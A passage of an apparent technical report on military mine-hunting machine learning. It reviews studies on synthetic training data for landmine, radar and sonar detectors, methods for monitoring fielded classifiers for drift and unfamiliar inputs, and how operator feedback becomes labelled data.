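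In the American study *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between synthetic and real training images on smaller targets. They trained two landmine detectors on images, taken from a drone or simulated, that combined visible light and heat. They kept most training sets at 10,756 images and varied the synthetic share, so that the amount of data could not explain differences between those sets' results. They tested every model on the same 1,320 real images.

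The RF-DETR detector scored 73.1 when trained only on real images and 36.5 when trained only on 3D renderings. The YOLOv11 detector scored 71.4 and 23.0. Replacing half the real images with renderings lowered RF-DETR's score by only 1.7 points, and the researchers conclude that synthetic images can replace up to half of a real training set with negligible loss. But the remaining half still contains 5,378 real images, far more than a navy is likely to have of a new mine.

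Adding synthetic images without removing real ones raised YOLOv11's score from 71.4 to 76.3 but lowered RF-DETR's from 73.1 to 69.8. In the TNO experiments, synthetic data had always improved a version of RF-DETR. The results may differ because the TNO team had at most 24 real images per class, whereas the landmine team had thousands.

Replacing real images with renderings also hurt performance more at the higher altitude. Averaged over both detectors, models trained only on real images scored 85.7 from an altitude of 5 metres and 59.7 from 20 metres, while models trained only on renderings scored 51.8 and 10.5. Anti-personnel mines, which are smaller than anti-tank mines, were hard for every model to detect. Models trained only on real images scored 48.3 on them, and adding all the synthetic images raised the score only to 50.3.

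Making synthetic images look more realistic does not reliably make them more useful for training. Li and colleagues used a second network to make their renderings resemble real drone images, which reduced a measure of the difference between the two in brightness, colour and edges from 31.95 to 5.74. But replacing 30 percent of the real images with these refined renderings lowered the two detectors' scores by 17.0 and 19.4 points, compared with 2.8 and 1.4 for the unrefined ones. The researchers suspect that each processing stage added its own distortions. They had also trained the refining network on an older set of mine images, so the experiment does not show that refinement is harmful in general.

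A smaller sonar experiment had a similar result. *Syn2Real Domain Generalization for Underwater Mine-like Object Detection Using Side-Scan Sonar* (Agrawal, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods of generating sonar images of mine-like objects. The method with noisier, less realistic images produced better training data. Training on both real and generated images raised average precision by about 60 percent over training on real images alone, but the test used 100 images of one cone-shaped type of mine.

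Several studies that Hofmeijer and colleagues reviewed found that varied synthetic images helped more than realistic ones. Variation makes the training data more likely to cover real conditions. Realism still matters where it affects the signal that identifies the target. In the landmine study, replacing real images with renderings reduced performance more when heat contributed more to the image, because the simulated temperatures were only approximate.

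The review also found that adding a few real images to a synthetic training set often improves it substantially. One possible reason is that real images discourage the model from relying on shortcuts, such as a rendering artefact that appears only around targets, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow.

To show that synthetic data helped, a study must compare training on synthetic and real images with training on the same real images alone. *UnrealEvent* (2026) reports such a comparison for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. A detector pretrained on synthetic data scored 0.074 on real vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fine-tuning on 2,436 real images raised this to 0.606. A detector trained from scratch on the same real images did as well or slightly better, so the improvement came mainly from the real data. In the TNO study, which made the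 same comparison, the synthetic images did help.

### Radar classifiers trained only on simulation

Sometimes developers have no real images of a target but know its shape. The French defence ministry has funded research on this problem for synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected by a moving antenna. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers entirely on simulated radar images of ten vehicles. They used 3D models downloaded from the internet without adjusting them to match the test vehicles.

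The test images came from MSTAR, a public collection that US government laboratories recorded in 1995 and 1996, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). Classifiers trained with an established simulator correctly identified 80.6 percent of the real images. A newer simulator, Salsa, raised this to 86.4 percent, and using both raised it to 87.9 percent. The classifiers mostly confused similar vehicles. They identified a bulldozer 99 percent of the time but mistook about a fifth of the T-72 tank images for the older T-62.

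A follow-up experiment shows how much such results depend on the simulated surroundings. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the ground changes the vehicle's signature. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, kept the vehicles the same and varied the ground. Accuracy was 77.9 percent without these reflections, 79.4 percent with flat ground and between 82.3 and 86.4 percent with nine kinds of rough ground. Developers would not know in advance which ground to choose, but training on all nine kinds reached 87 percent. Salsa can produce 21,600 images in about seven minutes, so adding this variety takes little time.

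The MSTAR vehicles apparently all stood on the same field, however, so the test on real images could not show whether varied training helps on varied ground. The researchers tested that only on further simulated images. A benchmark can also overstate how well a method works. Another team had reached almost 95 percent accuracy on a different radar collection, whose simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones, but accuracy fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable test.

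The French group reports similar accuracy in a blind trial with different vehicles and a different radar. The people who trained the classifiers had never seen the test data. This is better evidence than another score on MSTAR, which researchers have used for decades. But the method needs a reasonably accurate 3D model of the target, and a navy may not have one for a newly designed mine.

### Self-supervised learning on sonar images

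The 1,170 sonar images from the Portuguese Navy show how sensitive self-supervised learning is to its settings. Kwon and colleagues trained their network to minimise

loss = (1 − λ) × D + λ × S

where D is the average squared distance between the descriptions of different views of the same patch. S measures how far the descriptions of all patches depart from a standard bell-shaped distribution, which prevents the network from describing every patch identically. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

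The task was to sort patches into mine-like objects, other objects and empty seabed. The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. A network without pretraining or self-supervised learning scored 0.557. Compared with that baseline, self-supervised learning reduced the score to 0.312 when it used alterations designed for colour photographs, such as changes of hue and inverted tones, and raised it to 0.725 when it used alterations suited to sonar.

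The network pretrained on ImageNet scored 0.739 on its own. Self-supervised learning with an adjusted λ and added synthetic sonar patches raised its score to 0.820. The same procedure lowered the score of DINOv3, the rival network pretrained on 1.7 billion images, from 0.810 to 0.706. The researchers suggest that further training distorted what DINOv3 had already learned.

The main result is based on 110 test patches. The self-supervised stage used unlabelled patches from all 1,170 images, including those in the test set, and the researchers did not reserve a separate survey site. The large differences between settings are informative, but the small lead over DINOv3 is not evidence of better performance on an unfamiliar seabed.

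### Holding out a whole location

In the Polish sonar experiment, validation scores predicted performance on new missions poorly because near-copies of the training images could appear in the validation data. Reserving an entire location for testing keeps such near-copies out of the test data and stops a network from scoring well by matching a familiar seabed. The test score is therefore a more realistic estimate of performance in a new place.

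In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) did this with synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many pulses along a vehicle's track into a sharper image. Their dataset contained 500,000 image patches from three sea areas. They trained each network on two areas and tested it on the third, using each area as the test in turn, and averaged the scores.

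A small published network with under a million parameters reached an average precision of 55.4, while the best large network, with 58 million, reached 89.5. Without pretraining, the large network scored 53.2, so its size alone does not explain the improvement. Pretraining on photographs raised its score to 71.4. The rest of the gain came from augmentation and two techniques that limit overfitting: one shrinks the parameters during training, and the other randomly switches off parts of the network.

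The researchers also compared sources of pretraining on four networks. The figures below are average precision. They found no suitable ultrasound version of ResNet-101.

| Network | None | Ultrasound | Radar | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | – | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| ViT-Base | 58.0 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 64.3 |
| ViT-Large | 54.0 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

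Photographs gave the best result every time, although radar and ultrasound images look more like sonar images. Moore and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's size and variety outweighed the difference in appearance. A radar or ultrasound collection of equal size might do better, but they did not have one to test.

The score of 89.5 probably overestimates how well the networks would do on a fourth area. The researchers chose the training settings that gave the best average result on the three test areas, so the networks were partly tuned to the areas used to test them. A stricter approach would be to choose the settings using only the two training areas.

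The test sets also contained far more targets than a normal survey, about 7 for every 30 pieces of clutter. The researchers' validation data had one target for every 159 other contacts. If 90 percent of a classifier's alarms were real in such a test set, only about 20 percent would be real at the validation data's ratio.

A landmine experiment suggests that synthetic data could help when forces move to a new place. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026) describes a detector trained on labelled images from a site in Italy and tested at a site in the United States, where its F1 score was 0.393. A detector trained on 1,000 synthetic images scored 0.584 there. The comparison favours the synthetic method, which used a few unlabelled photographs of the American site that the other detector did not have. But a navy could also collect unlabelled images of a new site, because it can usually survey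 a strait before anyone has identified a mine there.

### What the experiments can show about a new mine

When researchers test two training methods on the same images, the difference between the scores is more reliable than either score, because an unusually easy or difficult test affects both. That difference may not hold for another detector, since synthetic data had opposite effects on YOLOv11 and RF-DETR. The absolute scores apply only to conditions like those in the test.

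None of the results gives the probability of detecting a mine of unknown design. The TNO detector was tested on new photographs of the 15 vehicle types it had been trained on. The French classifiers were trained without real images of their targets, but with a 3D model of every vehicle type in the test. They also had to assign every image to one of the ten types, so they would have misclassified any other type of vehicle. Recognising unfamiliar inputs requires other methods, which are part of monitoring a fielded model. Testing at a held-out location changes the seabed, but the targets there may be of familiar types.

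In a more direct experiment, developers would train the classifier on all mine designs but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each design. The sample size would be the number of designs, however many images there were of each. If the classifier recognised all ten of ten designs, the failure-free formula would support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that it recognises only about 74 percent or more of designs. That figure assumes that the next mine resembles a random draw from the same population of designs, but an enemy who knows what the classifier detects has reason to build something else.

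## Monitoring a fielded model: methods and test results

A classifier assigns even an unfamiliar mine to one of the classes it was trained on, and the crew may not learn of the error for weeks. Developers therefore look for indirect signs of error, such as images that differ from the training data. Sonar software has often lacked such checks. *Imaging sonar performance estimation* (O'Donnell, Pate and Cook, 2022) reported that most automatic target recognition algorithms could not assess their own performance or flag results that users should not trust. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) found only four papers on detecting out-of-distribution sonar inputs.

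### The layers of a monitored system

Full-stack monitoring means observing every layer of a system in use, from the sensor to the result of the mission. Monitoring any single layer is not enough, because some faults can be detected only in other layers.

| Layer | What the system logs | Faults it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Signal strength, gain settings, lost pulses, height above the seabed | A damaged or badly adjusted sonar | An unfamiliar seabed under a healthy sonar |
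| Input data | Brightness, texture and other features of each image | A new seabed or a different sensor | Whether the change affects accuracy |
| Model outputs | Classes, confidence scores, detections per kilometre | A sudden rise or fall in detections | Errors made with steady, high confidence |
| Software and hardware | Model version, processing time, memory, temperature | An outdated version, skipped images | Wrong answers from software that runs normally |
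| Operator behaviour | Accepted and rejected contacts, time spent on each | Careless checking, loss of skill, misuse | Whether the operator or the model was right |
| Mission result | Objects identified by divers or cameras | Actual false alarms and some misses | Mines that nobody has found |

Sensor logs matter because sensor faults can make a detector miss objects. Aubard and colleagues describe a vehicle that was surveying at the surface in windy weather when its sonar transducers came out of the water. The lost signal left black lines across the image, and the detector missed a wall. Thermal cameras can cause similar problems when they adjust their contrast automatically. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), detectors abruptly lost their targets after such an adjustment. A log of the camera's settings would help developers tell this fault from a real change in the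 scene.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate shifts in the world from faults in the pipeline that prepares a model's inputs. The distinction affects the remedy, because a navy may need to retrain its classifier for a new seabed but should repair a faulty sonar.

Operator logs are harder to interpret. If a sailor rejects 60 percent of the classifier's alarms one week and 5 percent the next, the classifier may have improved, or the sailor may have stopped checking. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for US defence programmes, covers operators' loss of skill, error and misuse as well as drift.

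### Measuring a change in the data

The population stability index (PSI) compares one feature, such as average brightness, in training and field images. The software sorts the images into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of training images in bin i and aᵢ is the share of field images. Suppose 60 percent of the training images are dark, 30 percent medium and 10 percent bright, and the shares in a new strait are 30, 40 and 30 percent. The PSI is then 0.46. Practitioners often treat a value above 0.25 as a large shift, but this is a convention and has no fixed relation to accuracy. The index also assumes that the chosen feature and bins capture the change that matters.

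Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are training images, y and y′ are field images, and k measures the similarity of two images' features. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set an alarm threshold, the software can repeatedly mix the two sets, split them again at random, and record how large a difference arises by chance. This method assumes that the images are independent, but successive images along a drone's track are not.

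In *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026) studied passive-sonar ship classifiers that adjust themselves using statistics from the latest batch of sixteen sound clips. These classifiers identified about 72 percent of known ships correctly when the clips were shuffled, but only about 42 percent when the clips arrived in their original order, in which a batch often came from a single ship. The experiment tested adaptation, but a drift alarm that treats each batch as a random sample would face the same problem.

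Some drift tests need more images than others to detect a change. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others with the same types of scene. The accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, fell from 98.2 to 84.4 percent on one of the new collections. They then applied drift tests to windows of 16, 32 and 64 images from that collection. Detection generally improved with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16 images, while a test based on Hellinger distance had a low rate in small windows. These rates count only shifted windows, so they do not measure how often the tests would raise false alarms on familiar images.

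False alarms also accumulate when a test runs repeatedly. An hourly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 71 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a day, if the results are independent.

### Scoring single images

Drift tests react when many images change. To detect one new mine on a familiar seabed, the software has to score each image separately. The classifier first produces a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into shares that add up to 1:

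p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

The largest share is the softmax confidence, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. Another measure, energy, also depends on the overall strength of the raw scores:

E = −ln Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose a model gives a familiar mine raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for "mine", "rock" and "seabed", and gives a strange object −1, −4 and −5. The softmax confidence is 94 percent in both cases because the differences between the scores are the same. The energy rises from −4.1 to 0.9, showing that the second object matches every class weakly.

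The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal description of the image, h:

D² = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (h − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m_c)

Here m_c is the average description of class c, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The distance is large if the image is far from every known class.

Each score depends on an assumption about unfamiliar objects. Softmax works if the classifier spreads probability across several classes when it processes them, and energy works if its raw outputs for them are low. The Mahalanobis distance works if the known classes form compact clusters of similar shape and the new object lies outside them. All three would miss a mine whose features in the network are the same as a rock's.

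As in ordinary mine detection, most alarms can be false when targets are rare. A detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate flags about 50 of 1,000 normal images. If the survey also contains ten images of a new mine and the detector flags eight, only 8 of about 58 alarms are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would leave about ten false alarms, but the detector would probably miss more of the new mines.

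In the aerial experiment, six scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately. Almansour and Tonguz reported AUROC values of 0.71 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image is scored as more unusual than a random familiar one. A threshold that correctly classified 95 percent of one group misclassified 83 to 88 percent of the other. Buyers comparing such figures need to know which group counts as "positive". *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), a test on images of marine plankton, found that false-positive rates changed considerably with that choice.

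The passive-sonar test was harder. Hu and colleagues trained classifiers on three of four ship types, then tested them on recordings of all four, with simulated changes in the hydrophone, the noise and the path of the sound. Each system's score, from 0 to 100, combined the share of clips from known ships that it accepted and classified correctly with the share of clips from unknown ships that it rejected. Softmax confidence scored 12.2, energy 13.8 and a method based on Mahalanobis distance 26.2. The researchers' own system, which combined several representations of the sound, scored 60.2. It adjusted its threshold to recent scores because a fixed threshold could not follow changes in the sea. If its two rates were equal, it would have made errors on about 40 percent of the clips in each group.

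### Shifts with and without a loss of accuracy

Research from US Navy and Air Force laboratories provides the clearest evidence that a shift alarm is a poor measure of accuracy. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle, with strong noise added. Their detector measured the distance between each test image and its nearest neighbour in the training data, and flagged the image if that distance exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold to flag about 1 percent of familiar images. The ranges below cover four representative classifiers.

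| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much higher viewing angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

Removing the noise triggered far more alarms than switching to real images did, but the classifiers made more errors on the real images. In the last group, which had only 114 images, the classifier with the most alarms was also the most accurate.

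The detector still gave some information about individual images. Among the real images from a similar angle, the classifiers correctly identified 52 to 78 percent of the flagged images and 76 to 92 percent of the rest. An analyst could therefore use the flags to decide which of these images to check first, even though the number of flags was a poor guide to overall accuracy.

The same mismatch also occurs in tabular data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes four such datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, on which five shift detectors all reached an AUROC of at least 0.9. Yet on each dataset, the model's loss of accuracy stayed below 4.84 percentage points, the paper's threshold for harm.

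In mine hunting, a brighter seabed changes the image statistics but may not affect a classifier that relies on an object's shape and shadow. If an enemy disguises a mine as a rock, the classifier may miss it even though the images look ordinary, and comparing image statistics would not give a reliable warning.

A more direct method monitors the model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's average loss in use exceeds an accepted level, while limiting the probability of a false alarm. Crews care about this result, but the test requires some correctly labeled field images.

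### Calibration and conformal prediction

A classifier's confidence is useful if it matches its accuracy, an agreement called calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. Testers group N labelled predictions by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent confident on average about 100 contacts and gets 80 right, and 60 percent confident about another 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 7.5 points. This figure describes field performance only if the labelled contacts resemble those in the field.

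Developers often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the raw scores 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 74 percent instead of 94. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose T on labelled data, and the correction may fail in a new setting. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in changed conditions, reports that calibration often fails in such conditions and is difficult to restore without labels from the new setting. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes first estimating the model's accuracy on the new, unlabelled images and then calibrating to that estimate, so any error in the estimate carries over to the calibration.

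Conformal prediction produces a set of possible classes instead of one answer. Developers set aside n labelled examples and give each a score for how poorly its true label fits the model's output, such as one minus the softmax share of the true class. For an accepted error rate α, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take as their threshold the score in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

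For a new image, the set includes every class whose score is no higher than the threshold. It contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is, although a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the new image are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. In practice, they have to come from the same distribution.

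The method can work with little data. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) trained a small network on 386 drone images of seven kinds of event, such as floods and fires, and used another 261 images to set the threshold. With a 90 percent target, the threshold was the 236th lowest of the 261 scores. Over 50 random divisions of the data, the sets on average contained the true class 91 percent of the time and held 1.75 classes. The rate fell to 83 percent in the worst division, which had only 112 test images. The test images came from the same collection as the others, so the experiment did not test the method in a new place.

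Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) ran that test on spacecraft images in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. Their system estimated a satellite's position and orientation, and they set its threshold on synthetic images and tested it on real ones. In the worst case, it gave a plausible set of answers that excluded the true one on 43.5 percent of the test images. They then used a second network to make the synthetic images look real and set the threshold again, which reduced these silent failures to at most 3.3 percent. The correction needed no labelled real images, but it needed unlabelled ones and a 3D model of the satellite, and a navy would have no such model of an unknown mine.

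*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed, by resampling a test set, that a change in class proportions can also break the guarantee. Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only to all contacts taken together. If one contact in 160 is a mine, a 90 percent guarantee can hold even when the prediction set for every mine leaves out "mine". Developers can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each class, but a 90 percent guarantee for mines then requires at least nine labelled mines.

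Developers can also give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the field data. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), this keeps the guarantee valid if the weights are correct and the relation between images and labels has not changed. If the data drift gradually, giving more weight to recent examples provides an approximate guarantee, whose accuracy depends on the size of the drift.

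### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of field accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. If the average is 95 percent, the estimated error rate is 5 percent. This works only while the classifier remains calibrated, and shifts in the data tend to make classifiers overconfident.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that also uses the class proportions in the training data. Suppose half of the training contacts were mine-like. In a new strait, the classifier calls 10 of 100 contacts mine-like and 90 harmless, each with 95 percent confidence. The method assigns 50 mine-like and 50 harmless labels to these outputs so that the total difference between outputs and labels is as small as possible. Sixty outputs get the label the classifier chose, with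 a difference of 0.05 each, and the other 40 get the opposite label, with a difference of 0.95 each. The average difference is 0.41, so the estimated error rate is 41 percent instead of the 5 percent implied by the classifier's confidence.

The researchers tested this on 71 radar recordings of ships and buoys off the Chinese coast, made hourly over three days with varying waves. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and tested it on the other 70. They scored each method by the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, which gives equal weight to mild and severe failures. When the task was to separate targets from clutter, the average gap was 32.2 percentage points for average confidence, 3.8 for the new method, and 2.2 for a version that limits the effect of extreme values. With five classes, the gaps were 38.3, 9.5 and 6.2 points.

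These results depend on the class proportions staying about the same. That was a reasonable assumption for one radar watching the same stretch of sea, which included two fixed buoys, but it is a poor one for mine hunting, where the crew is trying to find out how many mines there are. If only 10 of the 100 contacts in the strait were actually mine-like, the classifier could be 95 percent accurate and the method would still give an error rate of 41 percent.

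Other methods have the same kind of weakness. Zang and colleagues point out that evaluators generally cannot work out a model's accuracy from unlabelled data and the model's outputs without making an assumption about how the data have changed.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose a drone records 1,000 images in the rocky strait. The PSI for brightness is 0.46, and the out-of-distribution detector flags 180 images, compared with about 50 expected on familiar seabed. The monitoring software raises an alarm, then groups flagged images with similar features into clusters. One cluster contains 110 images of rock ledges, another 40 images with dark stripes, and the remaining 30 images belong to no cluster.

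An analyst first checks the sensor logs and finds that the sonar lost pulses while the drone recorded the striped images. The sonar needs repair, and the survey must be repeated. The analyst then draws a random sample of 100 contacts from the area with rock ledges, including some the classifier rejected, and a camera vehicle inspects them. All 100 are rocks, but the classifier marked 12 as mines. The 95 percent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 6 to 20 percent. The rate on sand was 1 percent, so the classifier has become less accurate on harmless contacts.

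The sample contains no mines, so the analyst still does not know whether the classifier misses more of them on rock. The crew could lay replica mines on rock and test the classifier there. Developers could also reproduce the shift on older images with known labels, as Leest and colleagues propose, and measure the change in accuracy. Leest and colleagues illustrated their method with predictions of which customers a company would lose. For sonar, developers would have to simulate how rock alters both a mine's echo and its shadow.

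If the classifier had marked only one rock as a mine and found all the replicas, the alarm would have been harmless. The team could add the rock images to the reference data so that the same seabed would not trigger the alarm again. Doing this automatically would be risky, because the monitoring software would come to treat any slow change as normal.

Clustering is also less dependable on sonar than this example suggests. Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues (2026), in *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?*, used a pretrained network to describe sonar images of the same patches of seabed taken on different survey passes. The descriptions worked well for recognising coral, but their reliability across passes was only 0.20, and the clusters barely agreed between passes. An analyst might therefore see a new cluster because the drone approached from a different direction.

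Observability platforms combine these steps in one product. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) contracted Arize AI to build one for AMMO, a Navy programme for underwater target recognition. According to DIU's catalogue entry, *Arize Ai*, the software monitors models and data, lets developers visualise and cluster images to identify new targets faster, and supports rapid retraining. DIU says the department also needed to get data off its systems efficiently and to compile models for particular hardware. The entry gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Many of the statistical tests are available in free software, including the libraries that Almansour and Tonguz compared, so a buyer would have to judge a platform mainly by how well it connects alarms to labelling and retraining.

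### Monitoring at sea and on closed networks

Most monitoring products are designed for a steady flow of data to a central server, which an underwater drone can't provide. Water absorbs radio waves, so a submerged drone usually communicates by sound at low data rates. At 5 kilobits per second, a 200-kilobyte image takes more than five minutes to send, while a summary of 20 numbers takes a fraction of a second. The drone can therefore calculate its own drift measures, send brief alarms and store the images until the crew recovers it.

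Someone also has to decide in advance what the drone should do after an alarm, because there may be no analyst able to respond. It could survey the area again from another angle or mark its results there as unreliable. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends, among other methods, runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the complex one and takes over if the complex one breaks set limits. The simpler program can keep a drone from hitting the seabed, but it cannot recognise a missed mine unless it has an independent way of detecting mines.

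Small onboard computers limit which methods a drone can run. Almansour and Tonguz measured 0.15 milliseconds per image for the fastest single-image score and 3.7 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance. Both times are short, but the researchers used a data-centre graphics processor and excluded the time the main network took to analyse the image. For drift tests, filling the window may take longer than the calculation. A drone that records one image per second needs 64 seconds to fill a window of 64 images, during which it travels 128 metres at two metres per second. Conformal prediction adds little computation because the drone only stores the threshold and compares each class's score with it.

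A navy can't send secret sonar images to a vendor's cloud service, so it has to install and maintain the monitoring software inside each classified network. Developers on an unclassified network may then be unable to see the images that triggered an alarm. Security officers may also restrict summary statistics, because these could reveal where the navy is surveying or which mines its classifier handles badly.

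Ground truth is usually the last data to arrive. Zang and colleagues note that labelling radar data often requires manual verification, evidence from other sources or later analysis. The delay is a bigger problem when models change quickly. If a navy updates its classifier every week and divers take six weeks to identify a contact, the accuracy figure is for a version that is six updates old. The system therefore has to record which version produced each detection and keep the original image, so that testers can run the current version on it once the contact is identified.

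## How commanders' and operators' reports become usable data

Monitoring can show that a classifier's inputs have changed, but developers often learn of particular errors from its users. To turn a sailor's remark that the software keeps marking rocks into usable data, someone has to link it to an image, establish what was on the seabed, and get security officers' approval to send the result to the developers.

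### Corrections, edge cases and commanders' judgements

Operators correct individual outputs and report edge cases, rare or unforeseen situations in which a model is likely to fail. Commanders judge whether the outputs served the mission. Developers can use each kind of feedback differently.

| Feedback | Example from mine hunting | What developers can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of one output | A sailor rejects an alarm and marks the object as a rock | A training label, once an analyst has confirmed it |
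| Edge-case report | A crew reports that the classifier marks lobster pots as mines | A test case, and a request for more images of lobster pots |
| Commander's judgement | A commander says that checking alarms is delaying the clearance of a route | A changed requirement, such as a limit on false alarms per square kilometre |

Developers can also use a confirmed correction as a test case if they keep it out of training. They usually use an edge case for testing first, because one or two images add little to training but can show whether the next version still fails on them.

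*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is a history of the Maven Smart System, targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. It reports that General Michael Kurilla of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps assessed the project by how efficiently his unit handled targets, not by software milestones, which left the developers free to change direction. A commander's judgement of this kind contains no information about what any image shows.

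Operators' suggestions can also change requirements. Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas*, tested a network sensor at a National Guard cyber exercise with more than 300 participants. The feedback included two useful ideas, though neither provided data labels. One was to use the sensor's compressed logs on satellite links with little bandwidth, and the other, from an operator, was to apply the sensor's analysis to processes inside a computer.

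Joseph Welch, the official leading the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme, expects ordinary use of the software to supply training data. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a press briefing, he says that soldiers will not do much manual training of models, because their responses to recommendations are "a form of reinforcement training". This would save labour, but a soldier's response does not show whether a detection was correct. A soldier may reject a correct detection because the vehicle is already destroyed or lies outside the unit's area. Unless the software also records the reason, developers could train the next model to ignore real vehicles.

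### From a report to a dataset

Suppose a sailor in the rocky strait rejects an alarm as a rock and adds that the software has marked the same ledge on three passes. A complete record would look like this:

| What to record | Example | Why developers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The original sonar image and the sonar's settings | To run later versions on the same input |
| Model version | Version 14 | To tell a current fault from one they have already corrected |
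| Conditions | Rock ledge, 30 metres deep, drone heading north | To find similar images and reproduce the error |
| Output | "Mine-like", 91 percent confidence | To see whether the model was confidently wrong |
| User action | Rejected as a rock after eight seconds | To judge how carefully the sailor looked |
| Later ground truth | A camera confirmed a rock 19 days later | To replace an opinion with an established fact |

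The software can fill in most of these fields, leaving the sailor to add only the reason for the rejection. Ian Kalin, whose company TurbineOne sells AI software to the military, told Federal News Network in 2026 that nobody can ask soldiers to do more if data already overwhelm them. He also said that about 80 percent of national security professionals cannot reach cloud-hosted AI tools. He has a commercial interest in that figure because his firm sells an alternative to those tools, but a reporting form for a ship at sea still has to work without a connection.

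Ivy Sting 2, an exercise in Colorado, shows why the conditions in which data are collected matter. Soldiers and developers spent a week training NGC2's models to recognise wrecked vehicles on a firing range as tanks. The label suited the exercise because the wrecks were the targets. If the images entered a shared dataset without a note of where they came from, a later model might nominate wrecks as targets in a war.

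Next, an analyst triages the reports, grouping duplicates and deciding whether the cause was the sensor, the software, the model or a misunderstanding by the user. In the Finnish dissertation *War Machine Learning*, Vasankari (2026) traces a sonar model's failure to poor sensor data, which relabelling the images would not have fixed. The analyst then ranks the reports by possible harm as well as frequency, so that one suspected miss goes ahead of fifty false alarms on the same ledge.

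Triage can fail if staff assume the machine is right. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. When patients developed burns, hospitals dismissed the possibility of machine error, and the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible. By the time investigators found the software flaws, there had been six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. Analysts should therefore keep the reports they reject and compare them with later ones.

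An expert then labels the image, preferably without seeing the classifier's answer or the sailor's, and a second expert does the same. If they disagree, a third expert or a camera inspection can settle it. Some US programmes send their data to a central Pentagon labelling service, which Navy Captain Xavier Lugo describes in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). Before that, mature programmes arranged their own labelling, but their tools were often incompatible, and some programmes did not own the resulting data or could not share it.

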